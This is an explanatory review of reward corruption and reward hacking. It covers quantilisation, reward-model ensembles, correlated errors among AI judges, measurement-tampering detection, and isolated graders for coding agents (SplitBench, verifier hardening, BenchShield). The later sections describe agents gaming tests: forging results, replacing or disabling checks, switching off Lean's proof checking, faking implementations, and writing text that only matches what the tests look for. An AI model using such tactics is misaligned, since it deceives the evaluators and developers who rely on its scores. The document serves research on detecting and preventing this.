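### Are the conditions realistic?

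The limit q is plausible for accidental faults, such as a short circuit in the shower, but much harder to justify when the agent can create new corruption. The theorem assumes that the corruption function stays the same, and Everitt and colleagues list corruption that the agent can influence, such as a delusion box, as an open problem. If a robot attaches a false picture to its lens, its observations are corrupted in every room it enters, so almost every state can become corrupt at once.

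The agent must also know which state it is in. If a screen in front of the camera makes the kitchen look like the laboratory, the robot may trust a false report because it appears to come from a safe place. Everitt and colleagues leave this problem open as well.

Another assumption is that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report describes. A person who wrongly believes that a shiny floor is always clean will say so in the kitchen, at the dock and in the laboratory, and the reports will agree because they come from the same mistaken belief. The paper suggests that systematic human errors need different assumptions.

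Designers can make the conditions more realistic by controlling how they collect evidence. They could have people inspect a random sample of rooms after the robot has left, and keep the results on a computer the robot can't reach. This helps only if the robot can't leave a scene that deceives the inspectors. The designers also need a reason to believe their estimate of q, and long agreement between the reports doesn't provide one.

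### Choosing at random among good options

When there isn't enough information for cross-checking, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent explores every state, then chooses at random among those whose observed reward reaches a threshold δ, instead of always choosing the state with the highest reward. If the shower is one of many places with a high reward, the robot will probably end up somewhere else.

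Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, and the agent can stay wherever it likes. The paper also assumes that high rewards are common, so that at least 10% of states have a reward of 0.9 or more, at least 20% have 0.8 or more, and so on. The best threshold is then:

δ = 1 − √(1/1,000) ≈ 0.968

At least 32 states reach that threshold, so the chance of choosing the corrupt one is at most about 3%. The expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so the regret is at most about 0.06.

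Choosing at random helps because an agent's preference for high rewards tends to lead it to corrupt states. It would add nothing if those states were scattered by chance. Occasionally taking a random action doesn't help if many different actions lead to the corrupt state, because the agent will still keep ending up there. A quantilising agent instead chooses at random between destinations.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average rewards per step for a standard learning method, Q-learning, and for quantilising agents with two different thresholds:

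| Agent | Observed reward, one goal tile | True reward, one goal tile | Observed reward, four goal tiles | True reward, four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents earned far more true reward than Q-learning for about the same observed reward. With only one goal tile, they did much worse, and at the higher threshold they were hardly better than Q-learning. This grid did not meet the assumption behind the regret bound, because most of its tiles had low rewards.

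Individual runs can also differ widely from the averages. A quantilising agent that happens to choose the corrupt tile stays there and earns no true reward. Even with four goal tiles, if agents were equally likely to choose any of the five tiles, about one in five would still end up on the corrupt one.

Quantilisation is most promising when honest solutions greatly outnumber false ones and earn nearly as much. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilising agent could choose among the many winning routes for a slightly lower score. A robot that can invent hundreds of ways to block its camera would be more likely to choose a false solution.

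The version for more realistic worlds, where an agent can't stay in one good state, has to estimate the value of every fixed strategy before choosing one. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use and leave an efficient approximation to future work.

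## Does agreement among AI judges make a reward trustworthy?

A scale can check the cleaning robot's camera because dirt has weight. No instrument can measure whether an answer is helpful or a summary is faithful, so developers often train language models on scores from another model. Many developers combine several graders for the same reason the robot has several sensors. How much this helps depends on how often the graders make the same mistakes.

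### Reward models and judges

A *reward model* is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a single number instead of text. They train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If it gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers a is:

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises an option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the parameters to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

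A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model with written instructions to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Its verdicts can serve as the reward or as labels for training a reward model.

Both kinds of grader can be wrong, and an agent trained against them tends to find their errors. At first, the agent's answers improve. Later, their quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, a form of reward gaming.

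### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining a group, or *ensemble*, of reward models. The first takes the mean of their scores and the second takes the lowest. The third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, which is the variance of the scores multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of one half, the rules would treat three invented answers as follows:

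| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Bad, but fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.52 |
| Bad, but fools all five | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 8.8 | 8 | 8.72 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools one model above the good answer. The two more pessimistic rules do not, but all three rank the answer that fools every model above the good one.

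Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula, in which β sets the degree of pessimism:

−β log(average of e^(−r/β))

This gives the mean when β is very large and approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero. The first two terms of its series expansion give the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the last column of the table corresponds to β = 1.

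Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the models share a zero point. The training formula doesn't ensure this, because it uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of a model's scores wouldn't change its predictions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a term to the formula that pulls the sum of each pair of scores towards zero.

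Running five models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three small output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. *Weight averaging* also saves compute, by averaging the models' parameters to make a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that this method makes reward models more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of answer.

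An averaged model produces only one score, though, so there is no disagreement left to penalize. Averaging generally requires models that share the same *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, because otherwise the same position in two networks can serve unrelated functions. But models with the same pretraining are also more likely to share errors.

### What ensembles achieved in 2023

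Coste and colleagues simulated human opinion with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. They used its preferences as labels to train much smaller reward models, which they combined in groups of five. The models in each group had the same pretraining and training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree about that often.

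The first experiment used *best-of-n sampling*, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, as measured by the large model. Neither of the two pessimistic rules led to overoptimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

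Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for diverging from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied the effect of shared pretraining, mostly with human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, each with a different random seed. They then trained every copy five times as a reward model for each task. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate.

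The reward models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected, especially if their pretraining differed. Two models with different pretraining, each choosing the best of 16 answers, picked different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks. This variety made ensembles more useful. In best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, a single reward model's choices beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%.

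Even members that were pretrained separately all shared some flaws. An assistant trained to be helpful used lists in about 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% in the human data. When models were trained to write high-quality summaries, the summaries doubled in length. When they were trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims reduces the chance of error.

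Reward models trained on the same data can share a flaw. In the human data that every reward model learned from, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and training the agent turned this slight preference for length into a large one. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline answers but make the same wrong guesses about answers far from their training data.

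*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) repeats the point that ensembles with varied pretraining still share some failures. It also cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to its errors.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

AI judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

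On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

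*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that this kind of figure depends partly on the questions, because two unrelated models may both choose a wrong option that is especially tempting. That helps explain the agreement, but if all the judges on a panel choose the same wrong answer, they will reward it whatever the reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply by being right. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

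(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time. Both would be wrong 4% of the time, and a third of those wrong answers would match, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

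Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Judges' scores rose with similarity even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but Kim and colleagues describe how it could. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct.

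### Counting effective votes

Shared errors reduce the amount of information in a vote. Suppose each judge's error has variance v and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ (rho). The average error of n judges then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. With independent judges it would be v / n, so the panel is worth only this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As a panel of AI judges grows, the number of independent judges it is equivalent to approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If ρ is 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

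Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two related datasets the best judge beat the panel.

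Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous panel would almost never have been wrong.

More recent panels have the same problem. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions in online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts, which were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels on choosing the better of two answers. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time.

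| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models combined with prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.56 between two judges' errors makes it much more likely that both are wrong on the same case. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong on 0.64% of cases when their errors are independent, but on about 4.8% at this correlation.

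Effective votes measure information rather than accuracy. The *SynthAVE* panel was still more accurate than each of its members, and the three leading models were right more often than the ten judges, even though the ten had more effective votes. Kohli found that established methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

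All these figures come from fixed sets of questions. An agent that searches for reward will encounter the judges' shared errors more often, as the robot did with its sensors' errors.

### Telling real success from falsified measurements

If every grader can be wrong at once, designers need another way to tell which unanimous verdicts to believe. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a detector can do this. Each example has several measurements of one outcome. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not.

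The detector gets a trusted set of simple examples, whose measurements are always accurate, and an untrusted set, where some measurements are false but not labelled as false. This imitates the position of designers who understand an agent's early behaviour but not what it does after further training.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a simulated diamond in its vault | The shine, hardness and text description of the vault's contents |
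| Generated stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transaction records |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Whether an edited version has three features that meeting the condition would add |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 tests |

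In the first dataset, a program might remove the diamond, leave a rock of equal hardness and change the code that reports the shine and description. In the untrusted training data, one in five examples with three positive measurements was fake.

The simplest detectors were language models trained to predict the measurements. Roger and colleagues compared them with several methods that use such a model's internal activity:

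- One learns to recognize examples whose measurements conflict, on the theory that failed tampering leaves some measurements positive and others negative. It then looks for the same signs where all the measurements are positive.
- Another learns what distinguishes untrusted positives from trusted ones, and treats the strangest as fakes.
- A third erases the information that best predicts whether all the measurements are positive, then learns from the trusted examples using what remains.

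Researchers also tried withholding some untrusted examples during training, so that the model would be less likely to associate signs of tampering with a positive result.

Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For comparison, the researchers trained a detector on the true outcomes, which designers would not have in practice.

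Four methods beat the simple detectors on the diamonds. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that none of the four comes close to the comparison detector, but in their summary they write that all four do. On the stories, the three methods listed above beat the simple detectors but remained far from the comparison detector, which was nearly perfect. The first two methods also helped on the text properties. The simple detectors did better than the new methods on the programs.

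The results on programs may reflect the models more than the methods. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the models scored 0.93 for diamonds and 0.91 for stories when predicting whether all the measurements would be positive, but only 0.80 for programs and 0.75 for text properties. A model that can't predict test results is unlikely to contain much information about whether a program has fooled the tests. The researchers also created the fakes themselves instead of training an agent to tamper, so a detector may have learned patterns that real tampering would not leave.

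Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, later tested a related idea, using unusual activity inside the model to flag suspect training signals. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs to improve before it is used for high-stakes ones.

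A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's post about their datasets, objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. The objection is stronger for advice or research plans than for software, where developers can usually write more tests.

### Making graders' errors less alike

Small changes to a panel of AI judges add little independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their main dataset, judges given different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges given the same style. Training a second copy of one judge with a new random seed added only 0.11 effective votes.

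The evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different companies makes them less alike. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies were as alike as judges from the same one.

Mixing strong and weak models worked better, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three-model panel 68.0%. Designers therefore have to test whether the extra independence makes up for the weaker judges' mistakes.

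Giving judges different evidence could make them less likely to share errors that come from their training. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper recommends better models or *grounding*, tying answers to a source such as the text of the law. The vote's low accuracy is a good reason to try grounding, but it doesn't show how much grounding would help.

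Tests run a program rather than read it, so the computer executes a line of code correctly even if every judge misunderstands it. Tests also miss errors, and some incorrect programs in Roger and colleagues' dataset passed every test. But there is less reason to expect a judge to miss the same errors. The evidence for pairing tests with judges is indirect, because the correlations above are between language models, not between models and tests.

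Human annotators also share errors, but apparently fewer than AI judges do. Kohli lists 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for humans on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. With 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets, their selection method chose a plain majority vote every time, so the labels may be more useful for identifying bad judges than for choosing a voting rule.

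Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistically correcting the judge's bias can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Which cases people check also matters. In Kohli's experiment, someone who reviewed only the disagreements would never have seen the 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. A random sample of 100 unanimous verdicts would have contained about nine of these errors. In training, the sample also has to be unpredictable to the agent, which could otherwise learn to behave well only when a person is going to check.

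## How well do isolated graders protect the rewards of today's AI agents?

Many of today's agents write software, which a grader can check by running it. Benchmarks and training tasks for coding agents therefore often base the reward on tests.

But the grader runs a program that the agent wrote. That program may contain instructions aimed at the grader that take effect during grading, after the agent has stopped. If the program has access to the tests, the correct answers and the score file, it can read or change them.

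### How a program can interfere with its own tests

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, sort the known attacks on coding benchmarks into six classes:

| Class of attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading the answers | A model retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already calculated |
| Forging results | A file in the submitted code overwrites the reported result of every test |
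| Changing the checks | A model replaced the scoring program with one that accepts everything |
| Using one test to affect another | A program's Python half replaces its C half before the grader tests the C half |
| Attacking the grader through its inputs | A program reports a number so large that the grader runs out of memory |
| Misusing permitted network access | Agents left one another notes on a server that supplied software packages |

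Changing the checks is function tampering, and forging results is input tampering. Reading the answers alters nothing, so write protection does not stop it.

Most benchmarks run the agent in a *container*, which has its own files and processes but shares the operating system's core, the kernel, with the rest of the machine. This does not necessarily protect the grader. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, runs its tests in the same container where the agent worked. DeepSWE, a set of tasks that add features to existing software, runs its tests in a fresh container, but only after installing the agent's changes there. The standard grading program for SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, also starts a fresh container, but it reads the test results from a log that the agent's code can write to.

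These openings are easy to exploit. BenchJack, an automated auditing program, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving their tasks.

### Separating the work, the test and the verdict

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a framework that applies privilege separation to grading. In their running example, a DeepSWE task, the agent has to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` takes every second character and returns "ace". In the original benchmark, one test program runs this expression and compares the result with "ace", so the agent's code runs in the same program that contains the right answer.

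SplitBench divides the job as follows:

1. The agent works in its own environment, where it can try out the language as often as it likes. When it stops, SplitBench shuts the environment down and copies out the source files that the agent changed. Test files and compiled programs stay behind.
2. SplitBench adds the changed files to a clean copy of the original software and builds the language from them.
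3. In a fresh environment without network access, a small program called the *adapter* runs `"abcdef"[::2]` and returns whatever comes out. The adapter does not contain the right answer.
4. A trusted grader called the *Oracle*, which runs elsewhere and holds the right answers, compares the returned value with "ace".

Suppose the agent's code takes over the whole test environment and replaces the adapter. It can then report that every test passed, but the Oracle checks only the returned values. To pass, the code has to return "ace", and the environment doesn't contain that answer. If the tests are thorough, returning all the right values is effectively the same as adding the feature.

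The design needs only two secrets, the hidden data (the expected answers and any unpublished test inputs) and a random number that SplitBench uses to generate fresh inputs for tests that need them. Everything else about the grading can be public, much as a cryptographic tag can use a public formula with a secret key.

The returned values could still be used to attack the Oracle, so SplitBench accepts only one data record of limited size and fixed form, and it caps the Oracle's time and memory. If a value makes the Oracle crash or hang, the agent fails that test. Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets a fresh environment, so the Python half of a program can no longer replace the C half.

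SplitBench still depends on trusting the container software, its own code and the people who wrote the tests. Houlamy and colleagues don't claim to prevent escapes through flaws in the container software, because such an escape would defeat every boundary they set up.

### What SplitBench stopped

The researchers tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, and succeeded with 180. Fourteen of the other 22 needed something SplitBench does not support, such as a running server or a speed target. AI agents did the conversions, at a median cost of about $10 per task. One agent wrote each conversion and another reviewed it. The reviewing agents found security problems in 67 tasks.

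A stricter grader is useful only if it still accepts honest work. Two ordinary agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted the tasks, and both SplitBench and the original graders marked the resulting files. The verdicts matched in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed. In another 12, the agent had changed the test files or added faulty tests of its own. The remaining disagreement involved a program whose results depended on timing.

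The figure leaves out one error that favours SplitBench. Two conversions did not grade some of GPT-6.1 Sol's files because the files contained a kind of shortcut link, so seven comparisons are missing.

During conversion, the agents also wrote 429 attacks tailored to the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers included a conversion in the study only after it had rejected all its prepared attacks. The original graders' result is more informative, because it shows that over half of the attacks worked on graders that people use to compare AI models.

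A separate attacker provided a better test. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass every converted task without solving it, once knowing only SplitBench's design and once with the grading code as well. It never had the hidden answers. The model's own safety restrictions stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the rest ended like this:

| Result | Attacker knew the design | Attacker also read the grading code |
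|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |

When given the grading code, the attacker passed 42 of 168 times, or 25%. In 33 of those cases, the original tests were too loose. One task is to find the number of tokens (units of text) in a dataset, but the test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in a file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

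Both conversion mistakes were ordinary slips. In a chess task, for example, an AI agent left the right move in a comment in the Oracle's code, and the AI reviewer missed it. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion unless the benchmark has gone through a similar attack campaign.

The three faked implementations were possible because the adapter has to load the agent's code to run it. In one, the agent was supposed to make a library reject certain unsafe text. Instead, it left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that detected the unsafe text and reported a rejection. The reported values were correct, and the Oracle cannot check how a program produced them.

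The researchers told the attacker not to try escaping its container or attacking the network components, because the model's safety restrictions otherwise stopped it. They reviewed those parts separately. The lack of flaws in the last rows of the table is therefore evidence about the grading, but not much evidence about how well the container isolates the attacker.

For comparison, the same attacker was also run against the original graders. Only 96 attempts got past the model's safety restrictions, which is too few for a general claim. The original graders accepted 71 of them, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files.

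### How much of the protection depends on secrecy?

Few benchmarks keep their answers away from the agent's code as strictly as SplitBench does. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) started with a simpler separation and then fixed the remaining vulnerabilities.

The system first runs a known solution to see which files it changes, then sets up a separate environment for the grader that receives only files from those locations. The tests still run alongside the agent's code in that environment. GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, then alternates between the roles of attacker and fixer. The attacker reads the grader's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the grader or further restricts which files it can receive. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version, for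 up to 15 rounds.

The researchers tested the results with stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs. The table gives the attack success rate of Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, together with how often it solved the tasks honestly:

| State of the grader | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known tricks as hints | Attacks after reading the grader | Honest attempts solved |
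|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separated and repaired | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation removed very few vulnerabilities. Opus 5 succeeded 96.1% of the time when it could read the grader's code, but usually failed when it couldn't. Designers who saw only the first column, which covers attackers without the code, would overestimate the protection because more than half of those attacks failed.

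Repair did close holes, since the informed attacker's success rate fell by another 33 percentage points. But the difference between 12.1% and 63.1% means that about half of all attempts failed only because the attacker had not read the grader. That protection lasts only while the grader's code stays secret. The code can turn up in a model's training data or on a website the agent is free to visit, and many tasks may then lose that protection at once.

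The hints made the original graders easier to beat, but after separation Opus 5 did worse with hints than without. Most of the published tricks no longer worked, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed advice loses relevance when the environment changes. A benchmark that tests its defences only against known tricks would therefore look safer than it is.

An attacker that had read the grading code succeeded in 25% of attempts against SplitBench, compared with 63.1% here. The two studies used different tasks, attackers and rules for counting a success, so the difference can't be attributed to the designs alone. But it is consistent with a difference in where the answers are kept. Test scripts often contain the expected answers, so anyone who reads the scripts also gets the answers. SplitBench stores the answers separately, so publishing its scripts reveals less.

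### What made the repairs work

The repair loop depended on an attacker that could read the grader. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access during repair, Opus 5's informed success rate ended at 91.2% instead of 63.1%. Without separation, it ended at 92.8% regardless of how many repairs the fixer made.

Repeated attacks also exposed problems that a single round missed. In one task, the agent had to fix a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. The separated grader received the agent's entire project folder, including fake tests that replaced the real ones. The fixer restricted the transfer to a single file and added its own tests. The attacker then disabled a comparison function that the new tests relied on. Later repairs had to stop the submitted code from overwriting that function, skipping tests or exiting early. When Opus 5 attacked with the code in view, it succeeded in all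 three attempts against a version repaired only once, and in none of three against the version that had gone through the full loop.

More rounds bring smaller gains. The informed success rate fell to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15.

Repairs can also stop honest agents from solving a task. The fixer's changes therefore had to pass a review, accept every known honest solution, and let a new agent solve the task from scratch. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions but blocked a file that a new and equally valid solution needed. Without any of these checks, the informed attacker's success rate dropped further, to 57.5%, but honest agents succeeded in only 71.2% of their attempts.

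Results were similar on KernelBench, where agents write faster programs for graphics processors. Separation alone cut Opus 5's uninformed success rate from 93.1% to 3.1%, and repair brought it to zero. Opus 5 still succeeded 81.1% of the time after reading the grader, so testing only uninformed attempts would have made the defence look perfect when it wasn't.

GPT-5.6 Sol decided which passes counted as cheating and was also one of the three attackers, which weakens the measurements. AI judges tend to share the mistakes of models like themselves, so it may have accepted some of its own cheating as honest work. The figures for Opus 5 avoid the most direct form of this problem, because there GPT-5.6 Sol was judging a different model.

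### What each kind of isolation removes

"Isolation" covers several measures that benchmark designers usually combine. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated what each would achieve alone. They first divided the safety of a grading process into seven requirements, which they call integrity dimensions:

| Dimension | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see hidden material, such as answers |
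| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader |
| Handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader |
| Reward provenance | The recorded score comes from the trusted grader's output |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests do not count as success |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers from one run do not help another |
| Semantic adequacy | Passing the tests means having done the task |

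Real attacks often break several of these in turn. In one example, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The grader ran in a separate environment and rebuilt everything from scratch. But the agent's submission, which arrived through the permitted handoff, included a setting that switched off part of Lean's checking, so the agent gained control of something that belonged to the grader.

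The comparison is based on which of 419 recorded episodes of cheating, on 178 tasks, each measure would have made impossible. A measure counts as removing a task's exposure on a given dimension only if it blocks every route recorded for that task on that dimension.

| Measure, used alone | Exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | 82–95% on each of the first four dimensions, and some on release and reset |
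| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of what a separate environment achieves on observation |
| Read-only task files | About a third on authority |
| Running the agent without administrator rights | About half on observation and authority |
| Restricting the agent's requests to the operating system | About 2% |
| Blocking outgoing network traffic | About 2% |

A separate environment is the best single choice. Read-only files stop an agent from editing the tests, but the agent can still change the software that the tests run on.

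None of the six measures helps with failure handling or semantic adequacy. A grader that treats a crash as a pass will do so in any environment. This happened in five of SplitBench's disagreements with the original graders. Designers can fix it by changing how the grader interprets a crash, as SplitBench does, but no equally simple rule makes tests capture the task.

These percentages describe routes that agents had already taken. The researchers did not run the agents again with each measure in place, and an agent that finds one route blocked may look for another. This happened readily during the rounds of attack and repair in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

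BenchShield includes 456 recorded runs, of which 314, or 69%, involved at least one attempt to exploit the grading. The researchers selected these runs from more than 31,000, keeping ones with complete records, and included cheating that somebody had deliberately prompted. Because the collection was meant to supply examples, the 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in general.

The selected runs are more useful for learning at what point in a run agents cheat. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through, and the median first success came 76% of the way through. Inspecting the starting files can reveal a way to cheat, but not whether an agent will use it.

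BenchShield tries to determine whether a run's score is legitimate from records the agent does not control, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. In a test on 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126, and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. It never certified a run that deliberately followed an exploit. A language model was right 36% of the time when given only the agent's own transcript and the result.

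### Tests that accept unfinished work

Weak tests caused most of the passes that SplitBench could not stop, and they affected at least 34 of its 180 tasks. In a separate audit, Zeng and colleagues had three models look for ways to cheat on 1,860 tasks without seeing the graders, and found exploits in 409 of them. Some of these left the grading process completely alone:

- A task required a change to how a service starts. The test searched for a certain line of text, so the agent added the line as a comment, which has no effect.
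- A program was supposed to diagnose faulty disks from their data. The agent's version looked at names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd".
- A program was supposed to copy a disk image. The agent's version created a second name for the same file, and the test found two identical files.

All of these are reward gaming, so the only direct remedy is a better test.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives examples of such tests from a benchmark in which agents build on their own code over 5 to 15 steps. One task asks for a program that lays out web pages. A single default setting is correct for most page elements, so an element earns credit only if all its layout values are right. Another task asks for an interpreter for the language Lua. A fake interpreter could pass many tests by running every program to the end without raising an error, so the test includes programs that must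 stop with one.

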